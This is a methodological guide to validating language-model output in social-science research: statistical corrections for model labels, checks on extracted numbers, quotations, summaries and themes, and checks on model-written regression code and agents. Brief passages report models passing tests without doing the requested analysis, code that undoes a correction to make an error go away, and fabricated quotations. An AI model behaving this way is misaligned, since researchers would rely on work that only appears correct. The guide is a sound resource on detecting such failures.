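The expected value is 0, which is the label the coders would give it. The same calculation works for any other article, however bad the model is, because the expected value of R/π is always 1:

Ŷ + 1 × (Y − Ŷ) = Y

The model labels 30% of the 20,000 articles "yes", which makes 6,000. The 500 held-out articles contain 15 false negatives and 35 false positives, so the corrected total is:

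6,000 + 15 × 40 − 35 × 40 = 5,200

This is 26% of the articles. Here are the three estimates the team could report:

| Estimate | Share opposing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All model labels, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.6 points |
| The 500 hand labels alone | 26% | ±3.8 points |
| Model labels with correction | 26% | ±2.8 points |

The uncorrected interval runs from 29.4% to 30.6% and excludes the corrected estimate. It is narrow because it treats all 20,000 labels as correct.

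The corrected interval is narrower than the one for the hand labels alone because the model's errors vary less than the labels themselves. The difference Y − Ŷ is zero for 450 of the 500 articles, and its variance is 0.098. The variance of the hand labels is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192, about twice as much. The model's 20,000 labels add a small amount of uncertainty of their own:

1.96 × √(0.098/500 + 0.21/20,000) ≈ 0.028

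For the question about scheme size, the team uses the corrected labels as the outcome in its regression. Estimated opposition falls from 36% to 26% for large schemes and rises from 24% to 26% for small ones, so the false gap of 12 points becomes zero, give or take about 5.5 points. With the hand labels alone, it would be zero, give or take 7.7. The team can rule out a gap of 12 points, but it could easily have missed a real gap of 4.

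Egami and colleagues, who developed this correction under the name design-based supervised learning, use a small statistical model's prediction as Ŷ instead of the language model's label. They train the statistical model on the hand-labelled texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as text length. They train it on some of the texts and apply it to others, so that no text helps to predict its own label.

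They tested the method on 18 datasets. On a misinformation dataset, a language model labeled 77.6% of items correctly, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. After correction with 100 hand labels, the intervals contained the true share in 96% of trials. The corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate from the hand labels alone.

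### Why the hand-labelled sample must be random

The calculation works only if the team knows each article's chance of entering the sample. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that hand-coding a convenient selection of documents, such as the most recent, the most ambiguous or the easiest, makes the correction invalid. If the housing coders picked short, clear articles, they would find few errors, and the correction would be too small. It would be too large if they picked only articles that had been hard for the model to label.

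Articles need not have equal chances of selection, as long as the team knows each chance and none is zero. For example, the team could give articles about large schemes twice the chance of selection and halve their weight in the correction. As in the held-out test, the team should leave out the 200 development articles.

Even with a perfect sample, the corrected result will repeat the coders' mistake if they have misunderstood the codebook, because the correction moves the estimate towards what they would have said. The correction also applies only to the outcome, which in the housing study is the opposition label. The model supplies the number of dwellings too, and if it misreads 180 as 130, the correction will not fix that error. The coders should record the true number of dwellings for the same 500 articles, and the statistician will need an extended method that handles errors in explanatory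 variables.

### Deciding how much weight to give the model

Statisticians have developed a method called prediction-powered inference. To estimate a simple share, it takes the average of the model's labels and adds the average difference (human minus model) between the labels in the hand-labelled sample. With a simple random sample, this is the same idea as the correction above, and it gives the same result for the housing study, 30% − 4% = 26%.

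A later version adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the model's labels count:

estimate = mean of Y in the sample + λ × (mean of Ŷ in the other articles − mean of Ŷ in the sample)

The estimate uses only the hand labels when λ is 0 and is the basic correction when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and that the right λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the hand labels alone.

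*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for the best λ and a simple rule for how many hand labels it saves. If R² is the squared correlation between the model's labels and the coders' labels, a team needs roughly R² × 100% fewer hand labels for the same precision. The team can calculate R² from the share of positive items, the model's recall, and the share of negative items that the model labels correctly. For the housing labels, R² is 0.57, so with the best λ, about 0.71, the team would need a little under half as many hand labels.

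The gain can vanish for a rare label. This table applies the housing model's error rates to a label that fits only 2% of articles. (With about ten positive articles in the sample, the figures for the rare label are rough.)

| Method, with 500 hand labels | 26% of articles positive | 2% of articles positive |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±3.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| Basic correction (λ = 1) | ±2.8 points | ±2.6 points |
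| Correction with the best λ | ±2.6 points | ±1.15 points |

For the rare label, the basic correction more than doubles the width of the interval, because the model's many false positives make Y − Ŷ vary more than Y does. The best λ avoids this widening, but the resulting interval is barely narrower than the one from the hand labels alone.

In practice the team has to estimate λ from its sample, so the weighted method is not guaranteed to do at least as well as the hand labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the method on comparisons where the model's preferences were only weakly correlated with people's. The method improved slightly on the hand labels, but the paper notes that even this improvement is not guaranteed with small samples.

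A team whose API returns probabilities should save the probability behind each "yes" or "no" in the run log, which takes little effort. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the full set of probabilities instead of only the most likely label can materially affect the precision of a corrected regression.

### Reversed signs and combined models

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show how badly a regression can go wrong with labels from recent models. They used about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress, which people had already labelled as civil or uncivil, and asked whether Republicans' tweets were more uncivil than Democrats'. They ran the same regression each time and changed only the source of the labels.

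The human labels gave a negative coefficient, meaning slightly less incivility among Republicans. All ten language model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5, gave a positive one, and eight of these were statistically significant. A team using any one of those eight would have reported the opposite of the human result. It might have checked the result with several other configurations and become more confident in the wrong answer.

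Timoneda and Vallejo Vera then imitated a researcher who had hand-labelled only part of the data. The correction brought every configuration to within about 0.02 of the human result. One of these configurations had mislabelled 48% of the tweets, with errors concentrated on the party variable.

The repair cost a lot of precision. These are the average widths of the 95% intervals when 10% of the tweets had hand labels:

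| Source of the estimate | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0.25 |
| Correction with the best model configuration | 0.30 |
| Correction with the worst model configuration | 0.46 |

Even the best configuration therefore did worse than no model at all. With hand labels for every tweet, the width was 0.08.

Combining several models recovered the loss, but the method of combining them matters. A majority vote relies on the models making different mistakes. In this dataset, pairs of the five best language-model configurations shared an average of 52% of their combined errors, compared with about 13% expected by chance. All five were wrong on 298 tweets, so a vote among them would have been wrong on those tweets too. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained on the hand labels, got 182 of them right, but the other five models would have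 outvoted it.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera instead used a stacked ensemble, in which a logistic regression predicts the human label from the labels of three open-weight models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The regression weights each model's "yes" and returns a probability, which replaces Ŷ in the correction. With 10% of the tweets hand-labelled, the interval was 23% narrower than with the best single configuration. The ensemble also beat the best single model on two other datasets, about political threats and campaign advertisements, but by smaller margins.

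A 23% reduction from 0.30 gives a width of about 0.23, roughly what the hand labels gave alone, so the case for combining models is weaker than it sounds. The ensemble had also learned its weights from a separate, fully hand-labelled half of the data. A team with few hand labels would have to learn the weights from the same small sample it uses for the correction, and might not do as well. The ensemble saved the researcher from guessing which model was best, but on the tweets it gave little reason to use language models for this regression at all.

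RoBERTa's labels came close to the human result without any correction. This comparison also favors RoBERTa, because it was trained on the full set of hand labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a researcher with only a small sample could not have known that the coefficient estimated from its labels was right.

### When model labels are worth using

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human and model labels, and their results favour using human labels alone. With 100 random human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to 30–38%. Corrections reduced false positives, but analyses that used them missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than those using the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about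 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

Corrections performed better in other tests. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared two corrections, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, with hand labels alone on four datasets. Both corrections came closer to the full human result on average, and design-based supervised learning usually came closest. On a misinformation dataset, however, design-based supervised learning did worse than hand labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. They used at least 200 hand labels because the corrections became unstable below that.

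The studies measured different things. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the full human result, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it fell on the same side of a significance threshold. An estimate can be somewhat closer to the human result and still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The datasets in Baumann and colleagues' study were also fairly small, with at most 10,000 texts and often fewer than 2,000. Once people have labelled 1,000 of 2,000 texts, using a model to label the rest adds little. The housing team has hand labels for only one article in 40, so it has more to gain from a model's labels.

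The team can work out from the held-out test how much the model helps. With the best λ, its 500 hand labels estimate the overall share as precisely as about 1,130 would without the model. At two minutes an article, labelling the extra 630 by hand would take each coder 21 hours. Writing and testing a prompt could easily take as long, so a team that wanted only the overall share might do better to skip the model.

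The comparison between large and small schemes needs more data. To narrow its interval to 3 points either side, the team would have to hand-label about 3,300 articles without the model, or nearly 2,000 with the model and the basic correction. Using the model would then save each coder more than 40 hours. The model also produces a list of likely opposing articles from the whole collection, which no hand-labelled sample can provide and which the project lead needs to describe the arguments.

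The team should make this calculation before paying for more labels. It should do so separately for each finding, because a model can help estimate the overall share but be useless for comparing groups. If the corrected interval is no narrower than the one for the hand labels, the team should report the hand-labelled result and use the model only to find articles. The team should state in its preregistered plan how it will choose between the two estimates. A correction removes the bias from each estimate, but a researcher who tries ten models, corrects them all and reports the only significant result is still selecting a result that is significant by chance.

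## Checking extracted facts, quotations, summaries and themes

A correction can remove the average effect of 2,000 wrong labels from an estimate, but it can't make up for an invented quotation in the paper. The housing team therefore needs separate gates for the facts the model extracts and the text it writes. Its plan could look like this:

| Output | Typical failure | Automatic check | Human check | Threshold | After a failure |
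|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwelling numbers | Outdated or missing number | The source sentence is in the article and contains the number | Find the right number in the article | Error rate below 5%, with 95% confidence | Revise the prompt and test it on new articles |
| Quotations and references | Altered or invented wording, works that do not exist | Match with the article or a library catalogue | Read every one in context | No fabrications | Remove it and find out how it got through |
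| Summaries | One side of a dispute is missing | Each claim has a source passage | Read the article first, then check for support and omissions | No side missing in 59 random summaries, no unsupported claim in any summary the paper cites | Extract the arguments of each side instead |
| Themes | A broad theme that its passages do not support | Each theme links to coded passages | Read the passages and search for contrary cases | No defensible number | Narrow, split or drop the theme |

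### A source passage for every number

The prompt asks for the number of dwellings and the exact sentence that states it, or "not stated" if the article gives no number. A script then checks that the sentence appears in the article and that the number appears in the sentence. It should ignore differences in spacing and recognise "two hundred and forty" as 240. If either check fails, a person looks at the article.

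This catches most invented numbers. It doesn't catch the bus-depot error, because the outdated figure of 240 flats is in the article. The script also can't find numbers the model missed, because an answer of "not stated" comes with no sentence to search for.

To check the scheme sizes a model has extracted from articles, a coder reads a random sample of the articles and records each error as a wrong, missing or invented number. A wrong number gives a scheme the wrong size in the regression, a missing one drops the article, and an invented one adds an article that should be excluded. The team should count the three types separately because a fix for one can make another worse. Asking the model for the latest figure may reduce wrong numbers, but pressing it to find more numbers may lead it to invent some.

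### Error rates in systematic reviews

Most of the evidence on data extraction by language models comes from systematic reviews, which use a fixed procedure to collect the studies on a question. Reviewers copy details from each study, such as the numbers of patients and deaths, into a table.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested how well ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted data from 36 studies about sepsis. For background details such as study design, between 81.6% and 92.4% of entries counted as error-free, depending on the model, though an entry needed only about 80% of its information to be right. For outcomes such as deaths, the range was 27.8% to 80.7%. Missing or incorrect values made up 91% of the errors. In its first session on outcomes, Gemini left out 136 values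 and fabricated one.

Those models date from 2024. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. By their counts, each model got about 85% of the fields fully correct and 6% entirely wrong. Most of the other answers were incomplete, such as an average without its range. These results are better, but they come from one small review, and the grader knew that the answers came from a model.

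Other results vary widely. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports an error rate of 5.2%. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, average accuracy was 73%, and the tool made at least one error in every study it extracted. The studies used different material and defined errors differently, so a team can't use any of their error rates as an estimate of its own.

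Errors also tend to cluster in particular fields. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* found 98 wrong values among 1,873 that Claude extracted from clinical trials, and 79 of them concerned numbers of participants. A team that looked only at the overall error rate of 5% would have missed this serious problem with participant numbers. Teams that extract several fields should therefore test each one separately.

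People make many extraction errors too. Training slides from Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, give error rates of 34–36% when one person works alone, 16–24% when a second person verifies the work, and 14–16% when two people extract the data independently. A team that rejects a model for any error expects more of it than of its own staff.

The best direct comparison is by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. In six ongoing reviews covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items, one group of reviewers checked values extracted by Claude and another worked without a model. The error rate was 9.0% with Claude and 11.0% without it, and the major error rate was 2.5% with Claude and 2.7% without it. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These results support using a model with a human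 check, but not using one alone. The Claude versions were old, the newest being 3.5 Sonnet. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan for a similar comparison with newer models.

The human check can lead to many edits. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, two rounds of checking changed GPT-5's extraction for 43 of 76 publications. The changes were minor, mostly to make descriptions consistent and to calculate figures that the publications did not state.

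### Questions with less definite answers

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, tested questions that go beyond looking up a value. They gave four models a paper about an agent-based model, which is a computer simulation of interacting individuals, in this case shop staff and customers. The models answered 44 questions, mostly about how the paper used data. Siebers and Frantz then ran one model, DeepSeek-V3, eight times and measured how similar its answers were, with 1 as the highest possible score:

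| Type of question | Example | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (one question) | What is the publication's reference? | 0.921 |
| Descriptive | What data did the researchers use? | 0.750 |
| Evaluative | How well does the paper report its data? | 0.586 |
| Explanatory | Why did they choose these data? | 0.551 |

Factual and descriptive answers need more than the minimal review Siebers and Frantz suggest because, as they acknowledge, their similarity measure compares the topics of two texts, not their correctness. Low similarity is more informative than high similarity, since it may mean that the source is unclear and a person should read it.

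Human answers can also be wrong. An earlier report written by people gave the simulation's purpose as prediction, while DeepSeek gave it as explanation and description. Siebers and Frantz judged DeepSeek to be right, and Siebers had co-written the original paper.

### How many clean items are enough

Suppose a coder checks 59 randomly drawn dwelling numbers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random items are all clean is

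(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5%, the chance of 59 clean items is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. That is below 5%, so the team can exclude an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. This is zero-failure sampling. Lower error rates take far more work to exclude:

| Error rate to exclude | Clean items needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

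The full set of results can contain errors even when a checked sample has none. If the model returns a number for 12,000 of the 20,000 articles, almost 600 of those numbers could still be wrong after a check of 59 finds no errors, and almost 120 could be wrong after a check of 299 finds none.

About 300 of the 500 held-out articles should then have a number from the model, and about 200 a "not stated" answer. The coders must already record the true numbers for these articles to correct the regression, so the gate adds little work. They test the two groups separately because wrong and invented numbers can occur only among the numbers, and missed numbers only among the "not stated" answers.

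If all 300 numbers were right, the team could rule out an error rate of 1% or higher. But if one of them were the incorrect 240 from the bus-depot article, a zero-failure rule would require the team to reject all 300, although one error in 300 is far below the 5% it can accept. Under the same rule, a model with a true error rate of 1% would fail even a 59-item test almost half the time.

The team can allow some errors if it sets the limit in advance. For the 300 numbers, eight or fewer errors rule out an error rate of 5%, and a model with a true error rate of 1% would almost always pass. For the 200 "not stated" answers, the limit is four errors. As with the labels, the team may not keep drawing new samples until one passes, because a model with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a single zero-failure test of 59 items but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

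A random sample may contain few of the hardest cases. Outdated figures are most likely in articles that give more than one figure for the number of dwellings. The script can pick out these articles, and the second coder can check extra ones from that group.

### Quotations and references

A script can check every quotation by searching for its exact words in the source, so there is no need to sample. But this only works if the prompt asks for exact words. Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, studied what cancer patients in China think about joining drug trials. They used Gemini Pro 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 alongside their own analysis of 11 interviews and 219 online comments. Their first prompt asked for two "key quotes or phrases" for each theme. In a pilot on 20 comments, this wording allowed paraphrases, which made the quotations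 hard to verify, so they changed the prompt to require exact quotations and kept that version for the full analysis. Two researchers checked every quotation against the source, and the team excluded any it could not find.

The new prompt's remaining weakness was that it asked for exactly two quotations per theme. A model may invent the second if the data contain only one. In Sanaei and Rajabzadeh's experiment, GPT-5 supplied evidence for a parliament the letter never mentioned, which is a good reason to ask for "up to two" quotations instead.

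A genuine quotation can still mislead. If a newspaper article quotes a resident as saying "The scheme will ruin this street", a research paper would be wrong to present those words as the newspaper's own view. Someone has to read the surrounding paragraph to check who is speaking and whether the model has cut off a qualification.

References need a similar check. A script looks up the title, authors and year in a library catalogue, and a person opens the work to confirm that it supports the claim. People reviewing a model's answer may not think to do this. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed a model's answers to scholarly questions. No more than three mentioned any specific type of fabrication when they had no guidance, but five found invented citation details when they were given a list of possible errors.

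The team accepts no fabricated quotations or references, because it can check every one it plans to publish. If a quotation fails the search, a person first looks for a harmless cause, such as a scanning error. If the quotation is fabricated, the team removes it, reconsiders any theme that relied on it and, if the script missed it, finds out why.

### Splitting summaries into claims

Suppose the model summarises the bus-depot article as "Residents oppose plans for 240 flats on a former bus depot." The project lead splits this sentence into claims that can each be true or false, and compares them with the article:

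| Claim or argument | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Residents oppose the plan | Two residents object | Supported |
| The site is a former bus depot | It is | Supported |
| The plan is for 240 flats | The developer has cut it to 180 | Contradicted |
| Missing from the summary | A housing charity is in favour | Omitted |

Two of the three claims are supported, and the summary includes one of the two sides. The project lead should read the article and list its arguments before opening the summary, because someone who reads about the angry residents first may not notice that the summary leaves out the charity.

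Omissions are worth checking for because they can greatly outnumber false statements. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared long answers by four models with those of experts who had read the same papers on microbes and cancer. Each model left out between 64 and 68 points that the experts had included. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements, and the two smaller models made two and seven.

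But the models also included 51 to 62 correct points that the experts had left out, so some of the models' omissions may reflect a different view of what was important. In *Using generative AI for text analysis, rigorously*, Powell (2023) argues that asking for a summary is asking for a judgement about what matters most. He suggests first considering whether different people would give similar answers. If they would, he suggests checking whether the model's answers fall within the human range and whether they lean to one side of it.

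Powell thinks a thought experiment is usually enough. If a finding depends on the summaries, it is better to run the test, for example by having the two housing coders each list the main arguments in ten articles. If their lists barely overlap, the instruction is too vague for a model as well. The team could then ask the model for every argument for and against construction, with the speaker and a source sentence, and combine the arguments under written rules. This is close to Powell's method of breaking a difficult judgement into simple searches.

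A threshold such as "90% of the important points" would be hard to defend, because the result depends on how the reader divides the article into points. It is much easier to tell whether a summary leaves out an entire side, so the team can use zero-failure sampling for that check. The team draws 59 summaries at random from articles in which both sides speak and rejects the batch if any summary leaves one out. The project lead checks every claim in the summaries that the paper cites.

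### Tracing themes and looking for contrary cases

*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026) presents a process that links every theme to the passages behind it. A small local model, Mistral 7B, read Danish interviews about family life, two questions and answers at a time. It assigned up to three codes (short descriptions of what a passage is about) each time and wrote a justification for each code. It then grouped the codes into themes. Ordinary software stored the links between passages, codes and themes, and kept a list of codes that fitted no theme.

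On the five test interviews, the model produced 10 themes, compared with a researcher's 19. Its largest theme contained 148 codes, compared with 54 in the researcher's largest. Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that the process caused these differences. The model created its first themes from 12 random codes and then fitted later codes into them where possible, so early themes may have absorbed material that needed its own theme. A team using this process should repeat it with the codes in a different order and check which themes appear again.

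The links also reveal problems that a list of themes alone would not. One theme, "Struggles in Education", includes codes for economic hardship and limited access to child healthcare. Another, about the impact of feminist movements, includes a code for someone not taking part in feminist activism. The model may have counted a contrary case as support for that theme.

Experts rated the model's justifications 3.80 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.73 for those written by people. These ratings covered only five short passages, and a clear justification does not prove that the model chose the code for that reason. *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis*, a student project by Baidwan (2026), examined how Google's NotebookLM coded eight interviews. The tool chose the codes first and then retrieved excerpts to support them. Its output described its coverage of the material as thorough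 and its confidence as "High" throughout, but gave no locations that would let anyone check.

Suppose the housing model generates the theme "Residents fear traffic from large schemes." The project lead reads the linked passages and removes any that concern parking or small schemes, then searches the other articles for residents who welcome a large scheme or who say traffic will not be a problem. The search should include articles labelled "no" and the arguments that fitted no theme. If most of the complaints are about construction lorries, the project lead should reword the theme to specify them.

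A theme isn't valid just because many passages support it, since twenty articles may repeat one press release. A single interview may also reveal something important. Agreement between analyses doesn't establish validity either, and a theme that one analysis misses may still be worth keeping. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the researchers and both models identified seven of the same themes, but only the researchers noticed that some patients valued trials for their contribution to medicine, and only DeepSeek proposed a theme about insufficient clinical data.

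The gate for themes therefore requires traceable passages, a documented search for contrary cases and a person's decision to accept, change or reject the theme, but no numerical threshold. Reflexive researchers may still object to the model's involvement.

### When a second model can check the first

A second model is most useful for finding possible errors that people then examine. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a search for factual errors in medical text in which adjudicators made the final judgement on 834 sections. GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of them. The adjudicators found errors in most of the 834, so a team relying only on its first human readers could have missed many.

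Skipping the human check whenever two models agree is riskier. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites a study in which extraction was 94% accurate when GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed, compared with about 80% for a single model. That would be a large gain, but models often make the same mistakes, as they did on the congressional tweets.

Vivekanantha and colleagues' results show how often this can happen. GPT-5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer in 56 of 384 fields, and Gemini 3 Pro in 58. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 56 × 58 / 384, or 8 fields. Both failed in 45. Some fields are harder than others, which could explain the overlap, but the overlap still makes agreement between the models weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Vivekanantha and colleagues also report that at least one model was fully correct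 in 95.1% of fields, but their table adds up to 339 fields, or 88.3%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better and were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.56, so the three models provided about as much independent evidence as

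n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

models with unrelated errors. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. This was a test of preferences, not extraction, so the exact figure may not carry over. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found the same problem when three models labelled students' mistakes in maths tutoring. The models agreed much more with one another (kappa 0.76–0.78) than with the human consensus (0.52–0.60).

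Asking a model to check its own work does not reliably fix its errors. Oami and colleagues tried a prompt that told each model to find and fix problems in its answer. ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on background details rose only from 81.6% to 85.0%, and it took more than twice as long. Gemini's accuracy on outcomes rose from 27.8% to 63.0%, but was still poor.

The team should test a checking model by planting errors of the kinds it wants to catch. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* reports a test in which researchers had entered the same study objective for every source, and the model approved it for all seven sources where it was wrong. If a checker catches 59 out of 59 planted errors, the team can rule out a miss rate of 5% or more for errors like those, although real errors may be harder to spot.

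Suppose the checker flags 400 of the 12,000 dwelling numbers. The second coder reads the articles those numbers came from and corrects any that are wrong. The coder then checks a random sample of the 11,600 numbers the checker did not flag, because only a human check of those can show how many errors both models missed.

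## Checking code and statistical results, including those of agents

Once the labels and dwelling numbers in the invented housing study have passed their checks, they go into a regression. A language model drafts the script, which joins the table of labels to the table of dwelling numbers, divides the schemes into large and small, and estimates the difference in opposition between the two groups. Each step can go wrong without producing an error message.

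### How working code answers the wrong question

Suppose some articles give the size of a scheme as "1,200". If the script can't convert text with a comma into a number, it may record the value as missing, and the regression then leaves the article out. The analysis could lose the largest schemes this way, and the only sign would be a slightly lower count of articles.

Joins can duplicate rows as well as drop them. Several newspapers may print the same agency story under the same headline. If the script matches the two tables by headline instead of by article number, a story in four newspapers becomes 4 × 4 = 16 rows and counts four times as much as it should.

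A script can also change a definition. The team counts a scheme as large if it has at least 100 dwellings, so results from a script that splits the schemes at the median number of dwellings would not answer the team's question.

The hardest mistake to notice is an unsuitable statistical model. The corrected labels include values of −39 and 40. If the prompt mentions only a yes-or-no outcome, the language model may write a logistic regression, which accepts only values from 0 to 1, and the script will crash. When someone pastes in the error message and asks for a fix, the new script runs because it replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This undoes the correction, because only the 500 hand-labelled articles now have the right labels and the other 19,500 keep the labels a language model gave them. The false 12-point gap between large and small schemes returns as a gap of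 about 11.7 points.

*Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on 425 statistical tasks, describes a case in which GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in a dataset but still fitted a linear regression and reported a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to extreme values, found none.

### Five checks for the housing regression

The gate for code starts with a written analysis plan, detailed enough for two people to write the same script independently. The housing plan specifies the corrected label as the outcome, a boundary of 100 dwellings, a join between the tables by article number, and a linear regression. It also specifies how the script handles errors in the dwelling numbers and which coefficient the team will use to answer its question.

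The second check is a set of small cases. The statistician makes up a few articles and works out the right result for each by hand before opening the script:

| Made-up article | Correct result | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dwellings "not stated" | Left out and counted | Treating it as zero |
| "1,200 homes" | 1,200, large | Losing the largest schemes |
| Exactly 100 dwellings | Large | A shifted boundary |
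| Same headline in two newspapers | Two rows | Four rows after the join |
| False positive in the held-out sample | Corrected label of −39 | A lost correction |

The language model that writes the script should not be able to see or edit these tests, because it may otherwise produce code that handles the five cases and little else. Kadam found a similar problem in the literature on code quality, where optimising for a single automated signal led to fixes that passed the software's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers.

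For the third check, the statistician simulates 20,000 articles with a known effect, say 30% opposition for large schemes and 20% for small ones. The simulation adds labelling errors at the rates from the held-out test and draws 500 articles for the correction. The script should recover the gap:

| Script | True gap of 10 points | No true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correction works | About 10 | About 0 |
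| Correction lost | About 20 | About 12 |

A single simulated dataset isn't enough, because the corrected estimate can miss by 5 points through chance alone. Over 200 datasets, the average estimate should fall within about half a point of 10, and around 190 of the 95% intervals should contain 10. A person should write the simulation, or at least check it closely, because if the same model writes both programs, the same misunderstanding may end up in both.

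Fourth, a colleague runs the whole analysis with one command on a clean computer that has only the raw files, the scripts and the listed software versions. This shows whether the result depends on a table someone corrected by hand or on a variable left in memory from an earlier session.

Finally, someone who has not seen the script writes the main regression again from the plan, preferably in another programming language. The two versions should agree on the number of articles in each group and then on the coefficient, to many decimal places. A difference in the third decimal probably comes from a few missing rows rather than rounding. Often the two people have read a sentence in the plan differently. If the team has nobody to spare, a second language model can write this version, but agreement would then be weaker evidence.

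The team should finish as much of the checking as it can before anyone sees the real coefficient, because people look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike. Until then, the script can run on the real tables with the opposition labels shuffled.

### When the right number comes from the wrong analysis

In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) measured how often code passes a numerical test without doing what the user asked. Their language models wrote programs that simulate electricity grids. One task was to change a transformer, disconnect a power line and report the lowest voltage in the grid. A program passed if it ran and returned the reference answer, to within about 1% for decimals. A program that did not disconnect the line could also pass if the lowest voltage was in another part of the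 grid.

Wu and colleagues sampled 610 programs that had passed and checked whether each had used the right grid, changes, calculation method and results table. Two power engineers reviewed the programs that automatic checks had flagged, and the audit examined unflagged ones separately. An estimated 81.5% of the passing programs had carried out the requested analysis. The false-acceptance rate was therefore 18.5%, or nearly one in five:

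false-acceptance rate = accepted programs that did the wrong analysis / all accepted programs

A team can use this rate to judge how far to trust a pass. The rate leaves out the faulty programs that the test rejected, so it is not the share of faulty programs that pass.

The audit also compared two ways of assisting the same models on the same tasks. The simpler method returned error messages and asked the model to fix its program, while the full method also supplied relevant documentation. In 170 cases, the programs from both methods passed the numerical test, but 34.1% of those from the simpler method had done the wrong analysis, compared with 12.4% from the full method.

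Stricter tests remove only some of the wrong analyses. Requiring a match ten times as close would have removed about two in five of them and fewer than 2% of the right ones. If 18.5% of accepted analyses were wrong initially, about 12% of those still accepted would be wrong. Automatic checks that re-ran the programs caught about nine in ten wrong analyses, but fewer than half of the programs they flagged were wrong. For every 100 accepted programs, an engineer would have to read more than 30 flagged ones, and about two wrong programs would still be missed. Wu and colleagues recommend using such checks to decide what an expert reads first, and they want an expert to review every output behind a critical operating decision.

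The figures may not apply to other work, because most of the models were well behind the best available, each task had a single answer, and Wu and colleagues were evaluating their own method. But they also had correct answers to compare with, which research teams usually lack. The housing team can check only whether its coefficient looks plausible, and a wrong analysis is much more likely to pass that test.

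### Setting limits for an agent

An agent could do the whole job, from preparing the tables to writing up the regression. The person in charge then sees the result of perhaps hundreds of small decisions. The team has to fix some things before the agent starts:

| What to fix | Rule in the housing study |
|---|---|
| Data access | A read-only copy, with the opposition labels in random order until the statistician approves the script |
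| Tools | Python and a list of packages, no internet, no passwords, one folder to write in |
| Stopping points | After preparing the tables, after the simulated data, and after the main regression |
| Approval | The statistician approves each stage, and the project lead approves any change to the plan |

Shuffling the labels lets the agent write and test its code without learning which version of the regression gives the desired result. A dated plan alone gives less protection because a researcher can run a released model on the data as often as they like, as Thomas and colleagues point out. The plan doesn't prove that nobody did this before writing it.

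The limits on tools matter because generated code can do anything the user's account can do. Wu and colleagues ran their programs with time limits and in a separate working folder, but they warn that this is not a security boundary. For real use, they recommend switching off the network and running the program in a container or virtual machine, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.

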